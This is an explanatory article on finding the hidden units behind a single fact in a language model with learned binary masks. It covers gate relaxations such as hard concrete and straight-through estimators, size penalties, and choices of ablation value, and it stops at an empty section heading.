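# Finding the hidden units behind a fact with learned binary masks

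## What it means to find the units that hold a fact

A learned binary mask is a tool for locating a piece of knowledge inside a trained neural network. Between input and output, the network computes long vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and each number in a vector is a hidden unit. The mask has one on/off entry per unit. An optimizer adjusts these entries while the network stays frozen, searching for a small set of units whose removal or replacement changes only that piece of knowledge.

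Most of this work concerns language models, networks that take a stretch of text and give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). They reproduce many facts, but nobody put those facts at known locations in the network. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that knowing the locations might help people correct a model's errors, keep it up to date, and prevent behaviour they find unethical.

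### A fact as a triplet

Searching for a fact in a network requires a narrow definition of "fact". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) uses the example of France, capital, Paris. To test whether a network holds this fact, a researcher gives it a prompt containing the subject and relation, such as "The capital city of France is", and measures the probability that the next token is "Paris". The network could succeed on one wording by luck, so Elhelo, Globerson and Geva write ten paraphrases for each way of posing the question.

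The triplet has a direction. Meng and colleagues found that after they edited a model's answer about where the Space Needle is, the reversed sentence, which starts from Seattle, needed a separate edit. "The capital of France is" and "Paris is the capital of" may therefore be separate facts to look for. The format also leaves out much that people would call knowledge, such as logical, spatial and numerical beliefs.

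### From the prompt to the answer

The networks in question are mostly transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector; in Llama2-7B, a model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every token position:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

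Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ comes from the attention heads, and $f$ comes from the feed-forward block (MLP). The running total $h$ is called the residual stream.

An attention head computes a weighted mixture of information from the current position and earlier ones. Attention is the only way the word "France" can affect the computation at the word "is". The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back to the original size. The MLP neurons are the coordinates of the longer vector after the nonlinear function. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ideally,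 "Paris" gets the highest probability.

Meng and colleagues looked for the point on this route where the fact enters. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's vectors. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. When they kept the noise but restored the clean vector at the subject's last token in layer 15, the model regained 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports a result that fits this account. Overwriting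 the subject's vectors with versions from early layers made attention up to 50% less likely to extract the right attribute.

For France, MLP neurons probably add information about the country at the token "France", and attention heads in later layers probably carry "Paris" to the token "is". This narrows the search to certain layers and positions, but it doesn't identify individual units, because restoring a vector restores all of its coordinates at once.

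### Masks over units, weights and inputs

Write $h$ for a vector of $k$ hidden units and $m$ for a mask of $k$ zeros and ones. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, define the altered vector as

$$\hat{h} = (1-m)\odot h + m\odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $b$ holds replacement values. An entry of 1 means "intervene on this unit". If $h$ is (0.8, −1.2, 0.3, 2.0), the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the replacement is zero, the network continues with (0.8, 0, 0.3, 2.0). Replacement with zero, an average or another constant goes by the name of ablation. If the new value comes from a run on a different prompt, the operation is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The meaning of 0 and 1 varies between papers. Elhelo and colleagues multiply the units by the mask, so in their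 notation a 0 marks a selected unit.

A mask over weights has one entry for every connection between units, so it can cut one connection into a neuron and leave the neuron's other connections in place. It is much finer than a mask over units, but it has far more entries to learn. Setting an MLP neuron to zero has the same effect as deleting its weights, which is why Bayazit and colleagues can build their neuron masks by switching all of a neuron's weights together. Otherwise the two kinds of mask differ, because a deleted weight is gone at every token position and for every prompt. An intervention on units can act at the token "France" alone, and it can put in a value taken from a prompt about Japan, which deleting weights cannot do.

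Masks over input tokens can identify which words a prediction depends on, but not where in the network the answer comes from. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced DiffMask, which learns which words of a prompt can be removed without changing the prediction. Applied to the prompt about France, it would presumably keep "capital" and "France".

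### Why nobody can simply try every set

A group of $k$ units has $2^k$ possible subsets, so four units give 16. The residual stream in Llama2-7B has 4,096 coordinates at one layer and one position, and the number of subsets has more than 1,200 digits, which is too many to test one by one. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) faced the same problem with weights in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*.

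A limit on the size of the set helps less than one would hope. De Cao and colleagues worked with an LSTM, an older type of language model, that had only 1,300 hidden units, and they put the cost of checking all combinations of up to four at more than $10^{12}$ evaluations. (Counted without regard to order, the sets of four number about $1.2 \times 10^{11}$. This is no more practical when every one of them needs its own replacement values.)

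Testing units one at a time takes only $k$ trials and was the usual approach for a long time, but it fails when units act together. Suppose two MLP neurons each raise the score of "Paris" enough to make it the model's top answer. The model still answers "Paris" with either neuron removed, but not with both removed. Testing them one at a time therefore gives each neuron a score near zero and misses the pair. This is a case of saturation, which De Cao and colleagues cite in the DiffMask paper as a reason leave-one-out tests underestimate contributions.

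A milder form of the problem arises when contributions simply add up, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that factual recall in language models is additive. Suppose "Paris" leads the runner-up by 3 points and six neurons each contribute 1 point to that lead. Removing any one of them does not change the top answer, but removing any four does. Measuring probabilities instead of top answers would reveal six small effects, but not which neurons to combine.

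There is some evidence that testing units jointly matters in practice, though it comes from grammar rather than facts. When De Cao and colleagues searched an LSTM for the units that determine whether a verb is singular or plural, all 25 runs selected units 79 and 498. An earlier study of the same network, which switched neurons off one by one, reported neither. The newer search also learned its replacement values, so joint testing may not fully explain the difference.

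Learned masks avoid checking every possible set of units by letting each entry take values between 0 and 1 during training, often through random gates with a hard concrete distribution. Gradient descent can then adjust all $k$ entries at once. Elhelo and colleagues train each mask for 2,500 steps, which takes far less compute than an exhaustive search. However, this method doesn't guarantee that the final set is the smallest one, or the only one.

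### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

What should such a set do? Elhelo and colleagues use three criteria.

The selected units are necessary for a fact if the model can't recall it without them. To test this, researchers set those units to zero, ask "What is the capital of France?" and check whether the probability of "Paris" falls to chance, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for a choice among four answers.

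Sufficiency means the selected units alone can bring the fact back. The researchers replace "France" with placeholder letters, so that nothing in the prompt identifies the country. Then they overwrite only the selected units with the values they had on the intact prompt. If the model answers "Paris" again, those units carried enough information to retrieve it.

Specificity means that other knowledge stays unchanged. With the same units set to zero, the model should still answer "What is the capital of Japan?" with "Tokyo".

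Each criterion is easy to meet alone. Zeroing every unit stops the network from producing "Paris", but also from forming a sentence. Copying every unit restores "Paris", and selecting no units gives perfect specificity. Meeting all the criteria with a small set of units is hard. It is also informative when units meet only one of necessity and sufficiency. If a network holds two complete copies of a fact, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. A unit that helps form any coherent sentence may be necessary for "Paris" even though it carries no information about France.

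### What else an intervention can damage

A test of specificity is only as good as the facts it checks. Randomly chosen facts make a weak check because damage falls close to the target, so researchers need to test closely related facts. Meng and colleagues showed this by editing weights. When they used ordinary fine-tuning to insert a new fact into GPT-2 XL, accuracy on unrelated facts barely moved, from 24.2% to 23.2%. On a separate set of edits, they tested neighbouring subjects, which share the target's relation and original object, and the success rate fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

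The nearest neighbours of the fact (France, capital, Paris) are facts with the same relation but other subjects, such as (Japan, capital, Tokyo) and (Italy, capital, Rome). A mask that selects units for capitals in general will affect these facts too, so it will fail to isolate the one about France.

A mask may also disrupt other attributes of the same subject, such as the language of France or its continent. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, to test for this. They run a prompt about the continent of Paris and insert part of the network's internal state from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia, but the same insertion should leave "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak". Two other papers give reasons to expect unwanted changes. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports sparse neurons in early layers that act as access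 points to an entity across many relations, though not for every entity. A mask that selected one of those would disrupt other facts about France along with its capital. In *Summing Up the Facts*, a prompt about the country of the Eiffel Tower ranked "France" first, but "Paris" third and "Europe" thirteenth, which suggests that attention also retrieved attributes the prompt did not require. Some changes to other attributes are correct, however. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country entails its continent, so an intervention that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia.

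Researchers disagree about what should happen when the same fact is asked another way. Bayazit and colleagues count it against a mask if the fact survives a paraphrase. Elhelo and colleagues do the same for paraphrases within one question format. But they also penalize a mask learned for the open question if it harms the multiple-choice or true-or-false version, because they want to know whether the network stores the fact separately for each format. A mask that removes the fact in only one format would succeed by their definition, but it would look like incomplete removal to someone who wanted the fact gone.

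The last thing to check is general language ability. Bayazit and colleagues track it through perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Damage to this ability can be obvious, as when one editing method that Meng and colleagues tried on Pierre Curie's profession left GPT-2 XL repeating the word "medicine".

### From pruning to single facts

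Learned masks began as a way to make networks smaller. Louizos and colleagues attached a trainable gate to each neuron and penalized the expected number of open gates (the L0 penalty), so that training and pruning happened together. In 2020, DiffMask applied such gates to the inputs and hidden states of an already trained network. In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush, in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, masked the weights of the language model BERT to find subnetworks that perform linguistic tasks, and De Cao and colleagues used sparse interventions to mask individual hidden units. Later work applied masks to facts. Bayazit and colleagues targeted small sets of triplets, 11 to 40 at a time, and Huang and colleagues masked units to separate the attributes of an entity. By 2026, Elhelo and colleagues were training one mask for each pairing of a fact with a question format, over the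 MLP neurons and attention heads of models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The masks often work. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the components selected for countries' official languages cut accuracy on that target by 29% to 89%, depending on the question format, and accuracy on everything else tested by at most 8%. But Elhelo and colleagues warn that a set of components can restore a fact without fully encoding it. Bayazit and colleagues found that searches from different random starting points gave weight masks for the same knowledge that overlapped by only 3% to 4%, and neuron masks that overlapped by 34% to 44%. The network may spread a fact over many parts, with each mask breaking a different one, or a good optimizer may be able to find, in almost any part of the network, a combination that changes the output. So a mask that removes "Paris" and leaves "Tokyo" and "French"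 in place may show where the fact is, or only that some set of units can change the output.

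## Turning an on/off choice into something gradient descent can train

Gradient descent uses the change in loss from a slight change in each number it adjusts, but a mask entry that must be 0 or 1 can't change slightly. Giving each unit a real-valued score and selecting the unit when its score is above zero doesn't solve this. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the mask unchanged, so the slope of the loss is zero. Raising a score from −0.01 to 0.01 switches the unit on, and the loss jumps. The number of selected units, which the optimizer also has to reduce, behaves the same way.

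The threshold is the only obstacle to training the mask with gradient descent. A frozen network can run with a mask entry of 0.5, which averages a unit's own value and its replacement, and backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients through a network) still works at that setting.

Several remedies begin by making the mask random. Let 1 stand for "replace this unit", as in the formula from De Cao and colleagues, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that entry $i$ is 1. The average loss over random masks then changes smoothly with the probabilities. Take the two neurons that can each keep "Paris" as the top answer without the other, and let the loss be 1 if the model still answers "Paris" and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is 0 only when both neurons are replaced, so the average loss is $1-\pi_1\pi_2$, and its slope with respect to $\pi_1$ is $-\pi_2$. When both probabilities are 0.5,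 each slope is −0.5 and gradient descent raises both. When $\pi_2$ is 0, the slope with respect to $\pi_1$ is also 0, because replacing the first neuron alone doesn't change the answer. Testing one neuron at a time misses the pair for the same reason.

The average has one term for every possible mask, which is too many to add up, so an optimizer has to estimate its gradient from samples.

### Score-function estimation

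The most general estimator is REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It rests on a rearrangement of the slope of the average loss:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[L(m)] = \sum_m L(m)\,\nabla p(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(m)\,\nabla \log p(m)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so it can be estimated by sampling masks. If $\pi_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a_i)$, where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then the slope of $\log p(m)$ with respect to $a_i$ is $m_i - \pi_i$. A training step draws a mask, runs the network, records the loss $L$, and subtracts a small multiple of $L\,(m_i-\pi_i)$ from each $a_i$. When a mask has a high loss, this update makes its on/off choices less likely in later draws.

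The network only ever runs with a binary mask, and the estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the two-neuron example with both probabilities at 0.5, the true slope for $a_1$ is −0.125, but the four possible masks give estimates of 0, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A third neuron with no connection to Paris has a true slope of zero, but its estimate is 0.5 or −0.5 whenever the loss is 1, so with thousands of irrelevant units, most of each update is noise.

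Subtracting a running average of the loss reduces the noise. De Cao and colleagues did this and still found REINFORCE several times slower than the gates described next. Stronger corrections need an auxiliary model or several runs of the network per step, as Louizos and colleagues point out. One newer estimator, DisARM, compares the losses of paired masks drawn with opposite noise. *Active Data Acquisition with Side Information via Discrete Diffusion Priors* (2026) uses DisARM to learn which pixels of an image to keep. A frozen model scores each mask and passes no gradient back. The best argument for this family of estimators is probably that it still works when the loss is just a count of right answers, or when the network is accessible only through its outputs.

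### The hard concrete gate

If the loss does have a slope inside the network, REINFORCE throws that information away. Louizos and colleagues keep it by replacing each mask entry with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 whose randomness comes from outside. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$$

Each unit has one trainable number, the location $\log\alpha$. The temperature $\beta$ is fixed, and lower values push $s$ towards the ends of the range. Once $u$ is drawn, $s$ is a smooth function of $\log\alpha$, so backpropagation can run from the loss through the network to $\log\alpha$.

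The variable $s$ follows the binary concrete distribution. Many papers call the same construction Gumbel-Softmax, because the noise term $\log u - \log(1-u)$ has the distribution of the difference between two Gumbel variables. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) prefers it to REINFORCE for pruning weights, although this means giving up exact binary samples during training. That is awkward for localization, because $s$ can come close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either, and De Cao and colleagues note that any non-zero value, however small, may leak information.

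So Louizos and colleagues stretch the range a little beyond both ends, from $\gamma < 0$ to $\zeta > 1$, and clip off what sticks out:

$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

Draws below 0 become exactly 0 and draws above 1 become exactly 1, which gives the hard concrete distribution. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formulas. The appendix by De Cao and colleagues swaps the two ends of the stretch, so code copied from it would turn open gates into closed ones.

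Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. With $\log\alpha = 0$, four draws of $u$ give:

| $u$ | $s$ | $\bar{s}$ | gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The chance that a gate is non-zero has a closed form, and this is what makes the size of the mask trainable. The gate is non-zero when $\bar{s}$ is positive, which means $s > -\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, or 1/12 with these constants. Undoing the sigmoid turns the condition into

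$$\log u - \log(1-u) > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha$$

The noise on the left has a logistic distribution, and it exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-t)$. Hence

$$P(z \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big)$$

With the constants above, this is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha + 1.60)$. At $\log\alpha = 0$ it is about 0.83, so the gate is exactly 0 with probability 0.17, exactly 1 with probability 0.17 by symmetry, and in between with probability 0.66.

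The sum of these probabilities over all units is the expected number of non-zero gates, or expected L0. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and every $\log\alpha$ at 0, the expected L0 is about 3,400, far from a small set. For a unit to have only a 1% chance of being non-zero, its $\log\alpha$ must fall to about −6.2. If all 4,096 units had that value, the expected L0 would be about 41. The L0 penalty is the expected L0 times a weight, and its gradient can be computed without sampling.

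When clipping sets a gate to exactly 0 or 1 on a draw, a small change in $\log\alpha$ doesn't move the gate, so it gets no gradient from the task loss. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge this and expect little harm, since networks with rectified linear units have the same property. But at $\log\alpha = -6.2$, a gate gets a gradient from the task loss on only about one draw in a hundred. A unit that the penalty removes from the set early will therefore seldom come back, even if it turns out to matter once some other unit is in the set.

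This makes the starting values important. If every $\log\alpha$ starts at 0, more than four fifths of the units are at least partly replaced on each run, and the network may be too damaged for the gradients to be useful. If they all start at −6, the network is intact but hardly any gate receives a gradient. Louizos and colleagues took their starting values from each network's dropout rate, the share of units that ordinary training switches off at random, but a search for one fact has no such rate to use.

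### Gates that stop halfway

After training, the noise has to go. Louizos and colleagues replace each random gate with

$$\hat{z} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

With the usual constants, this test-time gate is exactly 0 when $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4, exactly 1 when it is above about 2.4, and 0.5 when $\log\alpha = 0$. A gate of 0.5 is harmless in pruning, where it just halves a weight, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether a unit holds a fact. In an interchange intervention, it also gives the network the average of a value from a prompt about France and one from a prompt about Japan, and perhaps no real prompt would produce that average.

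De Cao and colleagues round entries with an expected value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. This rounding can change the outcome. Suppose "Paris" again leads by 3 points, and eight neurons contribute 1 point each. If training ends with all eight gates at 0.4, the intervention removes 3.2 points and "Paris" is no longer the top answer, so the training loss indicates success. Rounding then sets all eight gates to 0, and the model answers "Paris" as before. Gates at 0.6 would instead round to 1 and select all eight neurons, although any four would be enough. Because the training loss is measured with fractional gates, researchers need to round the mask and then rerun every test on the rounded version.

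The choice of penalty affects how often this happens. An L1 penalty is the sum of the gate values. In the example, it is 3.2 for eight gates at 0.4 and 4 for four fully open gates, so it favours the spread-out solution, which stops working when the gates are rounded. The L0 penalty is the expected number of non-zero gates. For eight hard concrete gates with a test-time value of 0.4, it is about 6.2, so in this case it favours the four open gates. De Cao and colleagues also put a separate limit on the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1.

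### A sigmoid with a falling temperature

Another relaxation uses no noise. Each unit has a score $a$, and its gate is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a/\tau)$, with a temperature $\tau$ that falls during training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, lower it from 50 to 0.1 in their version of differentiable binary masking (DBM), a method that learns masks from interchange interventions. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.51 at temperature 50, 0.88 at temperature 1, and 1 to eight decimal places at temperature 0.1. Early in training, every gate is near one half and can still move toward 0 or 1. By the end, most gates are close to one of those values.

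The method is easy to implement, and its gates add no sampling noise to the gradients. Its weak point is the temperature schedule. At temperature 0.1, the gate of a unit with a score of 2 has almost no slope left, so the unit stays selected regardless of the loss. The gate of a unit with a score of 0.05 ends at 0.62 and must be rounded to 0 or 1. The gates also start by mixing every unit about half and half with its replacement, which is far from the sparse intervention the researcher wants. If the temperature falls too quickly, the gates settle near 0 or 1 based on gradients from that unnatural starting state.

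### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard threshold and uses a false slope for it. On the forward pass the network runs with a gate $m$ of exactly 0 or 1. On the backward pass, the optimizer computes gradients as if the gate had been its underlying probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) writes this as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\; p(1-p)$$

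Since the network only runs with binary gates, rounding them changes little. But the gradient is biased, meaning that it is wrong even on average, because it uses the slope of the loss at 0 or 1 instead of the change in loss from switching between them. Suppose, for example, that replacing a unit completely overshoots a little, so that the loss as a function of its gate is $(z-0.6)^2$. The loss is 0.36 if the unit is left alone and 0.16 if it is replaced, so the unit belongs in the mask. However, the slope is −1.2 at 0, so gradient descent raises the score, and 0.8 at 1, so gradient descent lowers it again. A gate that opens whenever its score is positive will flip back and forth. If the gate opens at random with probability $p$, training stalls at $p = 0.6$. A plain sigmoid gate would also settle at 0.6, where rounding happens to give the right answer.

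Some versions add Gumbel noise, using a binary draw on the forward pass and the gradient of the concrete distribution on the backward pass. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a low temperature then gives little bias but high variance. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this straight-through version stays biased even in the limit of a sharp gate, where the fully relaxed gate becomes unbiased, although the straight-through version avoids the steepest part of the trade-off between bias and variance.

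### Controlling the size of the mask

Whatever the gate, something has to keep the mask small. The simplest way is to add a penalty with a fixed weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0)$$

A unit belongs in the mask only if selecting it lowers the task loss by more than the penalty weight $\lambda$. This makes $\lambda$ easy to interpret, but we can't tell in advance how many units a given value will leave, because that depends on the scale of the loss, the number of units and the fact itself. Louizos and colleagues showed how much the setting matters in experiments on a small image classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. A single penalty weight shared by all layers left 219 inputs and 214 and 100 hidden units, with an error of 1.4%. Separate weights for each layer left 266 inputs and 88 and 33 hidden units, with an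 error of 1.8%.

De Cao and colleagues fix the size limit instead and let the price adjust. They ask for the lowest task loss among masks with an expected L0 of at most $K$, and turn that into

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{z}\ L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(\text{expected L0} - K)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Gradient descent changes the gates to lower the expression, while gradient ascent changes $\lambda$ to raise it. $\lambda$ rises while the mask is over the limit and falls once the mask is under it. With 4,096 units and a limit of 41, a search that starts at $\log\alpha = 0$ is more than 3,300 units over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises fast. If $\lambda$ is still high when the mask reaches 41 units, as it may be, the search will keep removing units, and with hard concrete gates those units have little chance of returning.

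The constraint makes masks for different facts comparable by giving them all the same size limit. But it doesn't favor masks smaller than $K$, so a researcher who wants the smallest sufficient set has to lower $K$ step by step until the intervention stops working. Arora and colleagues also tested a hard concrete method with two multipliers that pull the mask towards a target size from both directions. It phases in the size penalty over the first 83% of training, so that training on the task loss can identify useful components before the mask has to shrink.

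### How the relaxations compare

Without a direct comparison on single facts, the broadest recent evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested several of these gates on 12 combinations of task and language model.

The masks covered whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results may not apply to single hidden units. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when everything outside the selected set takes its value from a different prompt, averaged over a range of set sizes. A random ordering of the components scores about 0.25. The score doesn't measure damage to other knowledge.

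On the validation problems, hard concrete gates with a target sparsity of 95% scored 1.35 and annealed sigmoids scored 1.48. On the test problems, with a target sparsity of 50%, hard concrete gates beat annealed sigmoids by about 0.15. The target sparsity therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between these two gates.

Arora and colleagues' method needs no size setting. At every step it draws a random budget $k$ and shifts all the scores by the same amount, so that their sigmoids add up to $k$. It scored 2.06 with 500 training steps, while the other two methods used 3,000. They also tested the method with other gradients. Using binary gates on the forward pass and the sigmoid's slope on the backward pass scored 1.96, so the bias of the straight-through estimator lowered the score only slightly. A cruder version, which passes the gradient to the scores unchanged, averaged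 1.70 and did about as well as a random ordering on two of the 12 pairings. Using the slope of a hard concrete gate on the backward pass did worst, at 0.58, plausibly because clipped gates pass no gradient. When the masks covered connections between components, the straight-through version scored higher than the fully soft one, 6.88 to 6.59.

They also checked whether the size setting changes which components a mask selects or only how many. They trained masks at six to nine sizes per pairing and measured how much of each smaller mask reappeared in the larger ones. On average, 97% reappeared with annealed sigmoids and 90% with hard concrete gates, with a low of 80% on a multiple-choice task. For components this large, changing the penalty mostly changes how many are selected from a similar ranking.

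## Choosing which units to mask and what replaces them

A researcher can attach these gates to almost any number the network computes. The result of the search depends on which units get gates, which tokens the gates apply to, and what value a unit takes when the mask selects it.

### The candidates

Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, has these candidates at each token position:

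| Candidate | Per layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream dimensions | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,024 |

Researchers often give an attention head's whole output one mask entry, even though it is a block of 128 numbers rather than a single hidden unit.

A mask over the residual stream usually covers the 4,096 dimensions at one layer and one token, such as "France" at layer 15. This assumes that the fact passes through that layer at that token. If attention in layer 10 has already copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt, an intervention at "France" in layer 15 can't change what was copied. Because the residual stream is a running total, a selected dimension may combine contributions from many heads and neurons, so the mask doesn't show which of them supplied the fact.

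Masking MLP neurons assumes that particular neurons write the fact into the residual stream. It locates the fact more precisely, since each neuron belongs to one layer. In the models that Elhelo and colleagues studied, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, both computed from the residual stream, and only one of them passes through the nonlinear function. Elhelo and colleagues multiply the product by the mask. Zeroing either factor would have the same effect, but with any other replacement it matters whether the mask applies to the product or to one factor. For example, if only one factor is set to its average, the neuron's value still varies with the prompt because the other factor does.

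Attention heads mostly move information between tokens. A mask over heads alone may therefore find the heads that carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt but miss where the network retrieves it. The same heads may also carry the capitals of other countries.

Elhelo and colleagues mask heads and neurons together. Because neurons outnumber heads by roughly two orders of magnitude, they divide the size penalty for each kind of unit by the number of units of that kind. With the counts for Llama 3.1 8B, selecting one head would add as much to the penalty as selecting 448 neurons. If every mask entry had the same penalty, selecting a head with 128 numbers would add no more than selecting a single neuron, and the search would presumably be biased towards heads.

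The best comparison of these candidates is in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how many units of each kind Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers ranked units by a gradient-based estimate of their effect rather than learning a mask, then kept the top-ranked units and set each of the others to its average. The sets of MLP neurons needed were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token) were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing them removed nearly all of it. The proposed explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which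 gives individual neurons a role that output coordinates need not have.

Arora, Wu and colleagues also studied a task closer to factual recall, in which the model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. These results make MLP neurons a sensible place to start, although neither experiment tested whether a set of neurons isolates one fact from neighbouring facts.

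### Why zero can be a bad replacement

Setting a unit to zero is easy, but zero may be far from any value the unit normally takes. Suppose a unit $u$ stays close to 10 on every prompt, and only its small deviations from 10 carry information about the country. A later neuron computes $n = \max(0,\ u+v-9)$, where $v$ is another unit, unrelated to countries.

| Prompt | $u$ | $v$ | $n$, intact | $n$ with $u=10$ | $n$ with $u=0$ |
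|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 10.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Capital of Japan | 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Unrelated sentence | 9.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Replacing $u$ with its average of 10 removes the information about the country and changes $n$ by at most 0.3. Replacing $u$ with zero silences the later neuron on all three prompts, so the network also loses $v$'s contribution, even though nobody intervened on $v$.

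This can mislead a search in two ways. If the loss mainly rewards a lower probability for "Paris", $u$ will look important because zeroing it breaks the later neuron. If the loss also penalizes changes to other predictions, the search won't select $u$, even though $u$ carries information about France.

Zeroing a large entry in the residual stream causes a further problem: it enlarges all the others, because Llama models divide the vector by its root mean square before each attention or MLP block. For the vector (10, 1, 1, 1), the root mean square is about 5.07, so each 1 becomes 0.20. With the first entry set to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and each 1 becomes 1.15, almost six times larger than before.

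### Averages and learned constants

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the unit's information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network processes the prompt as if it were a different one or enters a state that did not occur in training. In the example, zeroing $u$ causes a little deletion and a lot of spoofing. To measure what a unit contributes, we want only the effect of deletion.

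The average is usually a safer replacement than zero, but it can also be unnatural. For example, a unit that is −5 on half the prompts and 5 on the rest has an average of 0, a value it never takes. The choice of prompts to average over also matters. Averaging over questions about capitals keeps any signal from the unit that the question is about capitals, whereas averaging over ordinary text mostly removes that signal too.

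Li and Janson instead learn the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the unit set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the unit's average and improve it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that ignores the prompt can do better than the best constant, because the expected loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the losses for individual constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. They therefore attribute any extra loss from setting the unit to zero or its mean to spoofing.

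One comparison of the options used OpenAI's GPT-2-small, with attention heads and MLP blocks replaced one at a time. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. A matched prompt is the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Learned constant's loss as a share of this replacement's loss (median) | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
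|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the loss from zeroing was avoidable. Zeroing also produced the component ranking that agreed least with the ranking from matched prompts. The components were whole heads and blocks, tested on one task, and the gap may well be smaller for MLP neurons that are already near zero on most prompts.

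*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside networks, includes learned constants among its replacements. It trains these constants before the search for important components begins. Each constant starts at the mean and is trained for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss has not improved for 150 steps. Training them first leaves the search with fewer numbers to learn, but a constant that works when one component is replaced alone may not work when fifty are replaced together.

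### A value from another prompt

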